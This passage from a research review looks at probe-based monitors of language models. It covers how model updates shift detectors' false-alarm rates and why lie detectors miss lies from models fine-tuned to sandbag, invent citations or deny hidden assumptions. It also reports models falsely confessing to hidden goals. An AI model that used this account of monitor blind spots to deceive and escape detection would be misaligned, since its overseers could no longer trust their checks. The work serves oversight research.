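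The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, fell by more than half in one, and changed by a smaller factor in seven. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so no cell counts as a big drop.

Six of the updates turn a base model into an assistant. Shire and Kim tested all six on Aegis 2.0, so the results can be compared between families. The ratio in the table is the new false-positive rate divided by the old one, with its 95% range over random splits of the harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of tested layers at which the rate changed by a factor of two or more in either direction.

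| Model turned into an assistant | Ratio (range) | Harmful prompts caught, before / after | Change in AUROC | Layers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 17.4 (10.2–32.9) | 40% / 79% | −0.006 | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.8 (4.4–11.5) | 41% / 68% | +0.001 | 78% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.1 (2.4–4.8) | 38% / 57% | +0.004 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4 (2.0–3.1) | 42% / 54% | +0.005 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 (1.8–2.7) | 41% / 54% | +0.004 | 72% |
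| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 (1.3–2.0) | 37% / 43% | +0.004 | 22% |

Before the updates, the six detectors had almost the same error rates. Afterwards, the same recipe and target produced false-positive rates from about 1.6% on Qwen to 15% on Mistral. (Mistral's average ratio is 17.4 rather than 15 because it is the mean of the ratios from the individual splits.) Among 10,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, false alarms on Mistral would rise from about 100 to about 1,500.

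Mistral and Qwen are at opposite ends of the table by either measure, and the ranges of their ratios are far apart. The order of the models in between is less reliable, because OLMo 2 has a higher ratio than either Llama model at the layer its probe used, but fewer of its layers were affected. Mistral's ratio was also much higher than Llama-3's on the other dataset, WildGuardMix (9.5 versus 2.1).

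The detector's error rate rose most, in absolute terms, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one of Mistral's middle layers, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the detector flagged rose from 5% to 48%.

Qwen2.5 may have changed little because of its pre-training. The pre-training of its predecessor, Qwen2, already included instruction data, according to the technical report quoted in a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post about how base models respond to harmful requests. If Qwen2.5's did too, turning it into an assistant may have required less change. This is only a guess, since its post-training might also have been gentler.

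A base model's tendency to refuse doesn't seem to be enough to keep a probe stable. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that chat training strengthened a refusal direction already present in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen 1.5 model, yet Gemma 2 has the second-highest ratio in the table.

A model update can also disturb a detector when no chat training is involved. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from the Llama 3 base model to the Llama 3.1 base model, the ratio was 3.2, higher than for turning Llama 3 into an assistant. Yet a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The detector's owner would not have noticed the problem from a similarity measure or the AUROC.

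### Fewer alarms on Mistral-Instruct v0.2

Only the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 sharply reduced false alarms. On WildGuardMix, a detector set to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update flagged about one in 1,800 afterward (a ratio of 0.055). Detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Missed harmful prompts are harder to notice than a large number of false alarms. Reviewers would see fewer alarms, nearly all of them correct, and might conclude that the new model attracts less misuse. To find the missed cases, they would have to test the probe on prompts already labeled as harmful.

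The chat format didn't change between the two versions, so it can't explain the drop. Version 0.2 did change a constant in the model's encoding of token positions and remove a limit on how far back each layer can attend. But the same two settings changed between the v0.1 and v0.2 base models, where the ratio was 1.01. Post-training is therefore the likelier cause, although Shire and Kim tested the base models on a different dataset and with plain text, so their result can't fully rule out the settings.

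Both extreme results involve Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1. Scores rose sharply from the base model to v0.1, then fell sharply from v0.1 to v0.2. The instability may therefore come from one unusual release, so it would be rash to describe Mistral models in general as hard to monitor.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim propose modeling changes in the false-positive rate using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores.

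Let the harmless scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model assumes that the distribution keeps its shape. A prompt that was two standard deviations above the old mean is then two standard deviations above the new one, so an old score x becomes

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The detector raises an alarm when x′ reaches the threshold T. Solving for x gives the old score at which this happens:

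x ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁

The update therefore has the same effect on false alarms as moving the threshold on the old model. One can predict the new false-positive rate by counting the old scores above the moved threshold, without assuming the scores are normally distributed.

For model A, suppose the mean score on harmless prompts rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The old threshold of 2.326 is then (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2, or 1.52, standard deviations above the new mean, and 6.4% of harmless prompts score above it. The change in mean alone would have put 3.4% above the threshold, and the change in standard deviation alone 2.6%.

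Few harmless prompts score near a strict threshold, but their number rises steeply just below it, so a small shift in scores can greatly change the false-positive rate. If the scores of Mistral's harmless prompts were normally distributed and only their mean had moved, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce its false-positive rate of 15%. On the same assumptions, a shift of less than 0.2 standard deviations would produce Qwen's rate. Mistral's harmful prompts seem to have moved about as far as its harmless ones, since raising detection from 40% to 79% takes a shift of 1.1 of their own standard deviations. Because both classes moved together, the ranking of prompts barely changed.

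For the same reason, a shift multiplies the false-positive rate by less when the threshold is looser. On model A, a shift of 0.5 multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 but a 5% rate by only 2.5. When Shire and Kim set their thresholds for a 5% rate, Mistral's ratio was 5.2 instead of 17.4, and Qwen's was 1.2.

They recorded their predictions in their own repository, then tested the model on nine updates, at seven layers each. In 90% of these 63 cases, the predicted ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. Many of the cases were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that accurate in 17, compared with 9 for a simpler version that allowed for shifts but not changes in spread. Changes in spread therefore matter as well as shifts.

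The model estimates false alarms on a set of harmless prompts using the mean and standard deviation of those same prompts' scores after the update. It can therefore describe how an update changed the scores, but can't predict the effect of a future one. A detector's owner can still run a similar calculation on stored harmless prompts as a check after each update.

### General and safety training

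To see which kinds of training move the scores, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves with LoRA. They trained one adapter on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers.

After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6% for the general adapter and 21% for the safety adapter, against a target of 1%. After 100 steps, the rates were lower, at 1.4% and 10.5%. The subject of the training affected the rate far more than the number of steps did. A second safety dataset gave similar results, although some of its conversations contained prompts from the test.

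The average harmless activation moved further in safety training, and towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. At the layer the probe used, the movement was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction (about 88° after 25 steps), but with 4,096 dimensions, a large enough movement at that angle still changes the score a lot. For the general adapter, the angle was almost exactly 90°, so most of the movement had no effect on the score.

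This may explain why turning a base model into an assistant usually increases false alarms. Safety training may make a model react more strongly to anything that resembles a harmful request, including harmless prompts on the same topics. Shire and Kim offer a similar interpretation but haven't shown that it is the cause, and each adapter comes from a single training run.

### Supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2

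Developers usually release only the base model and the finished assistant, so outsiders can't tell which stage of post-training moved the scores. But OLMo 2 has a public checkpoint after each stage, and Tülu 3 has them from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Shire and Kim used WildGuardMix to train a new probe before each stage, then kept that probe fixed through the stage.

| Step | Ratio of false-positive rates | Harmful prompts caught, before / after |
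|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2: supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 71% / 90% |
| OLMo 2: preference tuning | 1.05 | 83% / 84% |
| OLMo 2: reinforcement learning | 1.06 | 83% / 84% |
| Tülu 3: preference tuning | 0.78 | 83% / 78% |
| Tülu 3: reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 83% / 81% |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause nearly all of the change in probe scores in OLMo 2, but that step also introduced the chat template. With a probe that read the last token, scores fell instead of rising, with a ratio of 0.53.

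In a separate test on OLMo 2, both the base model and the finished assistant received plain text, and the ratio was 3.1 on Aegis 2.0. Because the format was the same for both, the template can't explain all of the movement. If preference tuning and reinforcement learning change the scores as little on plain text as they do in the table, supervised fine-tuning must be responsible for most of it.

Studies of other properties also find that the largest change comes with the first stage of fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes refitted on several Olmo checkpoints. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction is only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. Shire and Kim also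 describe an anonymous study of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appears after supervised fine-tuning.

The information in the activations also changes most during supervised fine-tuning. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested OLMo 2 with lists that assign a task to each of several items, then asked for the task of one item. A refitted probe identified the right task 79% of the time on the base model and 95% after supervised fine-tuning, with little change afterwards. The model's own mistakes fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials over the same step.

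Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage after the base model in OLMo 2, so its effect could come from the method or from being first. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a branch of Olmo 3 that skips supervised fine-tuning. In a version trained with reinforcement learning to write code, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of refitted probes fell to 79%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a probe out of date when it is the first stage.

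Fine-tuning doesn't always move a probe's scores. Tsatsos examined reinforcement-learning checkpoints of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models and found that their activations had barely moved. The cosine between old and new activations for the same prompt was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. How far a training run moves the activations probably matters more than which method it uses.

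Results from one size of OLMo 2 may not hold for another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how much each training stage narrows the range of text that the model produces. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced this range by 42% and preference tuning by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference tuning had the larger effect, at 26% compared with 15% for supervised fine-tuning. These figures describe outputs, and activations may behave differently, but the reversal is a reason to repeat the probe test on the larger model.

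A detector can stay stable through a training stage that changes the model's behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports that during preference tuning, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The false-positive and true-positive rates in the table hardly changed at that step. The probe detects whether a request is harmful, not whether the model will comply with it.

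### Differences between the tests

Duan found large AUROC drops in more than 40% of the LoRA cells, while Shire and Kim found none in 18 cells. The median drop in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs was also smaller, at about 0.009 compared with Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim consider the difference unexplained because the two studies used different models, datasets and training runs.

Part of the difference may come from how the probes were built. Duan tested six fixed layers and read a single token. Shire and Kim used the best layer for each model and averaged over many tokens. They also tuned the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting its training texts too closely. Some of their probes lost up to 0.106 in AUROC at other layers, and up to 0.157 with a weaker penalty. When the probes read only the last token, the largest fall at the best layer was 0.048, in OLMo 2's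 supervised stage. Frozen probes may therefore preserve their rankings better when they average over tokens and use a well-chosen layer, although their thresholds can still fail.

The ranking of families is also weakly supported, because it rests on one update per model and only on models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The assistants received plain text without their chat templates, which isn't how people use them. A family whose assistant handles plain text badly could look unstable for that reason alone.

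In the other nine cells, all but one of which start from an assistant, the models received their proper templates. Only three of these cells had a rate that doubled or halved, compared with eight of the nine that start from a base model. The two groups also differ in format and in how the updates were selected, so this comparison doesn't establish that later updates are safer than the first one. Shire and Kim chose the second group by a rule they had fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first.

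They ruled out hardware as a cause. The same Mistral model produced slightly different activations on two types of graphics processor, but the ratio stayed between 0.9995 and 1.003 at every layer.

Researchers could run the same frozen probe on OLMo 2's base model and its fine-tuned successor, each with and without the chat template. Comparing the four results would show how much of the nearly sixfold rise in false alarms comes from the template and how much from the new weights.

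## Prompted lies, trained lies and the beliefs a probe needs

When an update only shifts a probe's scores, a new threshold makes the detector usable again. But lie detectors look for a conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs, so no threshold can fix them if the model has no belief that conflicts with its statement.

The case for using a probe as a lie detector rests on four premises:

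1. The model believes the opposite of what it says.
2. Its activations contain that belief at the layer and tokens that the probe reads.
3. The probe responds to the belief, and not to something else that set lies apart from honest answers in its training texts.
4. The belief affects the answer, so the two stay connected when the prompt or the weights change.

Some uses of a detector don't need all four. Cooney and colleagues note that a detector could help auditors even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. But concluding that a model has no hidden goal because the detector flagged nothing does require all four.

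### What would show that a model believes something

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. As with prompted answers, the statement may be a lie, a sincere error or a reflex. The output is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should raise an alarm only if the model still represents the sky as blue.

Asking a model more questions may not settle what it believes. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2023) points out that a language model's only behaviour is text, which provides much less evidence than the range of things people do. Everything in the prompt can also affect the answer, so no prompt can reveal what the model thinks independently of prompts.

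A more promising test is whether the model uses the supposed belief when nobody asks about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues apply this idea to facts that researchers have trained into a model in *Believe It or Not*. One of their criteria is whether the model uses the new fact in related problems, such as rough numerical estimates several logical steps away from it.

Most of the models that researchers have trained to deceive haven't passed such a test. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence of belief for most. Some are "password-locked", which means they do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. Their developers trained them to imitate a weaker model, and the developers of one set wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", so a probe that finds no lie in such a model may be right.

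A model can also deceive without contradicting any belief. Berger gives the example of a witness in *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it hid that he had also had personal accounts.

Berger's truth probes, trained and tested on bare statements, flagged about 80% of lies but only 47% to 57% of misleading answers that weren't false. When Berger asked three models to mislead without lying and gave them two examples, Gemma gave the misleading answer to 74 of 97 questions, Llama to 67 and Mistral to 22. Equally accurate truth probes would therefore miss more deception on Gemma and Llama than on Mistral, at least when a prompt asks for this kind of deception.

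### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues built their own test models to get better evidence of what a model believes when it lies. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours separately into Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. They kept 13 of the 14 resulting models and dropped one because it didn't lie consistently enough to be useful.

In two of the behaviours, the model assumes that the user is a woman (in one) or a man (in the other) and denies making the assumption. A third is deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English, but not in other languages. The other four are inventing citations in answers about AI safety, promoting itself, steering users away from harming animals, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically.

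To train each model, the researchers described its behaviour in a system prompt and collected the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions, including its written reasoning. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to these answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

In one example of the intended result, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery. The model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When a user asks directly whether the model thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and replies that it has no information.

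The researchers checked belief mainly through this written reasoning, discarding any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But they had also trained the models on such reasoning, so a model might have learned to write "the user is female" as a reflex.

They therefore tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. The gender models built on Qwen3.5 acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen3.6 did so in 78%. Many of the tasks have a reasonable answer that ignores gender, so a perfect score isn't expected. For comparison, an older model that other researchers had trained to treat users as female still assumed a man 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

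This is good evidence that six of the models hold the belief in some form, but the only evidence for the other seven is their written reasoning.

### The fall on trained lies

The researchers then asked each model about its own behaviour. They mixed these questions with similar ones that the model had no reason to lie about, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour.

They tested the three detectors from their 31-model study of prompted lies: the Apollo probe, the follow-up probe (which they call Did-You-Lie), and the log-probability method, which uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. As in that study, they trained each detector separately for each model, always on prompted lies, and set the thresholds using ordinary responses.

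| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted / trained lies | AUROC, prompted / trained lies | Best balanced accuracy on trained lies with a new threshold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Log-probability method | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.59 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance. The last column assumes that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, in which case the best threshold lies halfway between the two means and gives

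balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

The Apollo probe still ranks responses as well as the Did-You-Lie probe does, even though it looks useless at its threshold. The 13-point gap between them in balanced accuracy comes mostly from where their thresholds fall. But even with ideal thresholds, all three detectors would do much worse than they did on prompted lies, so most of the drop comes from a loss of signal.

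Refitting the probes didn't prevent this loss, so outdated weights can't be the cause. The probes had learned from lies that models were prompted to tell, but were tested on a different kind, lies that models had been trained to tell.

### The judge that reads the reasoning

GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the transcripts with the models' written reasoning included, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact of how they verified the models' beliefs. They kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed what the model believed, so the judge always had that evidence in front of it.

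The judge does much worse when there is no reasoning to read. On prompted lies, it scored 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-9B, which don't write out separate reasoning before they answer. The Apollo probe scored 0.84 and 0.77 on the same models. On the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which write out their reasoning, the judge scored 0.97 and 0.95. The ranking of detectors can therefore reverse between model families because of what the models write, regardless of what their activations contain.

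The researchers acknowledge a deeper difficulty. To prove that a model is lying, one has to establish what it believes, and any method of doing that is itself a kind of lie detector. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects. If a model concealed its belief in its reasoning as well as in its answers, its lies would be missing from the test set, and nobody knows how well a probe would do on them.

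### Prompting the same secret

The drop in probe performance from prompted to trained lies could come from the training or from what the lies were about. The prompted lies were wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained lies were denials about the model's own behaviour. A probe might fail on such denials even when they are prompted.

To separate the causes, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the system prompts behind the two gender secrets. The model told the same kind of lie without any fine-tuning.

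The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so it can handle this kind of denial. The fine-tuning therefore probably caused its lower performance on the trained models.

The other two detectors had already failed before any training. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, and the log-probability method had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70. Their poor results on trained models are therefore little evidence about the effects of training. The Apollo probe learned from true and false statements about the world, while "I don't know your gender" is a statement about the model's own knowledge. This difference may be enough to explain the probe's failure.

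The comparison covers one secret on one base model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning would have the same effect on the Did-You-Lie probe for the maths or citation models. It also doesn't show why the probe does worse after fine-tuning. The trained model may have learned to give its denial automatically, with no contrary belief active when it answers. Or the belief may still be active, but in a form that a probe trained on prompted lies doesn't detect. The bakery sentence and similar tasks make it less likely that the model has no belief at all, but it could use the user's gender when it translates and not when it denies knowing it.

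### False confessions on Llama

Lies about a model's own behaviour raise a further problem because the model may not have reliable beliefs about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and habits that it had not been trained to have. Depending on the set of questions, 17% to 27% of its answers were false confessions.

| Questions about | Llama-3.3-70B | Other unmodified models |
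|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | 4 of 22 | not reported |
| Deliberate underperformance | 3 of 11 | Llama-3.1-8B: 6; Gemma-3-27B and both GPT-OSS models: 0 |
| Four of the hidden behaviours above | 31 of 160 | Qwen3.5-27B: 1; Qwen3.6-27B: 4 |

The 160-question set is the best evidence of a difference between families. Three confessions out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 61%.

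The answers also depended on the wording. Llama said yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". It is hard to see what belief could explain both answers.

Many of the models researchers use to test lie detectors are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B. If one of them denies its hidden goal, it may be lying, or it may have no access to the fact, so a probe that doesn't flag the denial could be wrong or right. A similar lack of access might explain why the Did-You-Lie probe, which questions the model, did worse than the Apollo probe on this Llama model's prompted lies, though nobody has shown this.

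Newer models may not be much more reliable on this point. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent self-knowledge.

### Falsehoods that a probe reads as true

The premise that belief affects the answer gets less attention than the others. Ghosh (2026) tests it on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models in a November LessWrong post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*.

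Ghosh asked each model to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, up from 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true". A lie detector based on such a probe would tend not to flag these answers, even though the model gives the modern answer once the persona is removed.

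Ghosh then removed the truth direction from the activations. The usual way to do this is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) · w

The probe's score is then the same for every input. If the models' answers had relied on this direction, the persona's effect should have largely disappeared, but it shrank by only 0% to 13%. For a model whose acceptance rate had risen from 5% to 65%, shrinking that rise by 13% would leave the rate at about 57%.

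A probe placed where the model produces its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, so a probe can evidently track an answer closely without reading what produces it.

A probe can work on a fixed model even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads, just as a barometer can predict storms without causing them. But fine-tuning can then change either one without changing the other, so a probe that worked before may stop working with no visible change in behaviour.

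Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models might use beliefs about truth that lie along other directions or that no linear probe can read. Earlier interventions along truth directions changed the output of Llama 2 models, so these directions probably matter for some answers and not for others.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found smaller changes in the probe's readings. They trained Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared falsehoods Darwin would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether, with ones he would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. After simple fine-tuning, the models asserted Darwin's errors, but the probe's readings for these claims barely moved towards "true", and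 the models largely backed down when challenged.

Models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material such as risky financial advice has led to bad behaviour on many other subjects, behaved differently. Truth readings for some false claims rose substantially, and one of the models defended its claims about half the time. So a model that contradicts itself in two contexts may be acting in one of them, or its beliefs may have changed. A detector that assumes fixed beliefs will misjudge a model whose beliefs have changed.

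The probe's direction may depend on the persona too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona a model adopts, and that probes work better under some personas than others. A probe trained on the default assistant could therefore miss a signal that is still present under another persona.

### What recalibration could repair

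A new threshold helps when a probe still ranks true statements above false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on plain text and applied them to text in a chat template. The ranking held and only the offset of the scores changed, so correcting the offset would repair the detector. This would not work at every depth, because in Llama's shallow layers the ranking fell to chance.

Recalibration would only partly help the Apollo probe on the trained models. It could raise balanced accuracy from 0.52 to perhaps 0.68, but only at a threshold that produces many false alarms. If the scores for lies and honest responses are normally distributed with equal spread, the probe's AUROC of 0.75 on these models means it would catch about 9% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies would correspond to 33%.

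Changing the threshold does not help a probe separate falsehoods from honest answers when the model has no contrary belief, when it represents a misleading statement as true, or when the probe scores a persona's falsehoods like truths. Any threshold low enough to flag these statements would also flag many honest answers. If the model does hold a contrary belief but the probe misses it, a different probe might help, but a different threshold would not.

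Telling these cases apart requires reliably labelled examples of the kind of lie one is worried about. Prompted lies are much easier to collect, but all three detectors had AUROCs of 0.87 or more on them. A developer who tested the detectors only on prompted lies would have had no warning of how they would do on the trained ones.

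## Choosing training data and probe designs that hold up on more than one model

Cooney and colleagues trained all of their detectors on prompted lies. Detectors trained on other texts, or built with another kind of probe, might have caught more of the trained lies. If detectors on two models disagree because each probe learned something different from the same texts, better probe training might also make them agree more.

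Most experiments on this question train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, within a single model. A method could pass that test on both Llama and Qwen and still make different errors on each.

### How a probe learns an incidental cue

An incidental cue is anything that separates the two classes in the training texts but isn't part of the property the probe is meant to detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair data may contain one. In each pair, the model gives the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe's input leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so it usually doesn't show whether the completed statement is true. The probe may therefore learn to detect an intention to deceive, or merely the role of a disreputable character.

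In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

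Probes trained on the same texts could make different errors on two models, as a toy case shows. Suppose activations contain two numbers, one for deception and one for role-play. Every deceptive training example also involves role-play, and every honest example involves neither. On model P, deception adds 3 to its number and role-play adds 1 to its own. On model Q, deception adds 1 and role-play adds 3. A mean-shift probe then gets the weights (3, 1) on P and (1, 3) on Q, and a threshold of 5 lies halfway between the classes on both.

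| Input | Score on P | Score on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive training example | 10 | 10 |
| Honest training example | 0 | 0 |
| Lie without role-play | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless role-play | 1 | 9 |

The detector on P gets all four right. The detector on Q misses the lie and flags the harmless role-play, although the two detectors looked identical on the training data. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, but if half the examples in each class involved role-play, role-play would cancel out of the difference between the averages. The weights would become (3, 0) and (1, 0), and with a new threshold halfway between the classes, both detectors would get every case right.

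Hollinsworth and colleagues may have found a real example, though nobody has identified a cue that explains it. The probes they trained on other datasets raised far more false alarms on Qwen than on Llama. Other cues seem to mislead probes on different families in the same way, since probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging backwards on all five of the small Llama and Gemma models described earlier.

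### One instruction pair or sixteen

Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which training choices matter most. They varied the instruction pair, the layer, the facts the model stated and the tokens the probe read. They then repeated the sweep on Llama 3.3 70B, and it is their only result on two model families.

| Share of the variation in AUROC explained by | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
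|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instruction's wording evidently matters on both models, but the table doesn't show whether the same wording works best on both, or whether the resulting probes make the same errors.

These shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They wrote 57 instruction pairs, some about harmless behaviours such as joking, but tried only three layers on Gemma. Each of their twelve sets of facts held about 200 short statements. The small share for facts is therefore weak evidence about the value of more varied training data, such as long conversations or records of agents' work.

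They next tested the probes on ten deception datasets, using only Gemma. The probe with the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. They chose the best single replacement for those instructions using 150 held-out responses from three of the datasets, and it reached 0.721. They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and forgery. When they picked the best of the 16 resulting probes separately for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

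The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound on what choosing among these probes can achieve, because the researchers used the test labels to make the choice. A developer monitoring a deployed model has no such labels and may not know which kind of deception to expect. Picking the highest of 16 scores also favors probes that scored well partly by chance.

One dataset, which contains lies told under pressure about known facts, accounts for 0.032 of the 0.108 average gain. The original probe scored 0.374 on it, worse than guessing, and the best specialised probe scored 0.697. The average gain on the other nine datasets is about 0.084.

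Two further tests suggest that the gain isn't all luck. The probe that came first on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of these sets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These new sets favour specialised probes somewhat, because the researchers produced the deception by instructing the model, as they had in training.

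All three averages are too low for a good detector. If the scores for lies and for honest statements are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.689 detects about 5% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with 0.797 detects about 12%. Linear probes can do far better on the same activations. Probes that the researchers trained on part of each test dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

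### A few principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove incidental cues by restricting which parts of the activation a probe can use. Their results cover only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they don't compare model families.

They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction v₁ along which the training activations vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A probe limited to a set S of these components has the weights

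w = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ, summed over the components i in S

It learns one number aᵢ per component instead of 4,096 separate weights.

Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They searched the top 100 components for the set that gave a role-play probe the highest AUROC on the test dataset. The selected sets had only 8 to 15 components on average. The resulting AUROC is an upper bound, like Natarajan and colleagues' best-of-16 figure, because the search used labels from the test dataset, although they scored each set on examples held out from the search.

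To choose components without test labels, they showed a language model the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component. The language model described how the two groups of texts differed and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in each of two runs.

| Test dataset | All activation numbers | 19 components rated by a language model | Components chosen with test labels | Probe trained on the test dataset |
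|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from about 6% to 26% on insider trading, and from about 3% to 4% on sandbagging. On another insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

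The components that an ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation. This fits the idea that such a probe relies on cues specific to its training texts. However, Yoo and Skapars didn't check whether the model uses the chosen components when it deceives.

Applying the method to Qwen would require starting again, because Qwen's activations have their own principal components. If the language model found a clean contrast on one model and only mixed ones on the other, the method could widen the gap between the two models' detectors.

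### FAR.AI's broad training set

*Telling FIBS* instead trains the probe on much more varied data. FAR.AI's training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply.

A reply of "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No". The probe therefore can't succeed by recognising a word or by noticing that someone lied earlier in the conversation. The researchers also balanced the two classes and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

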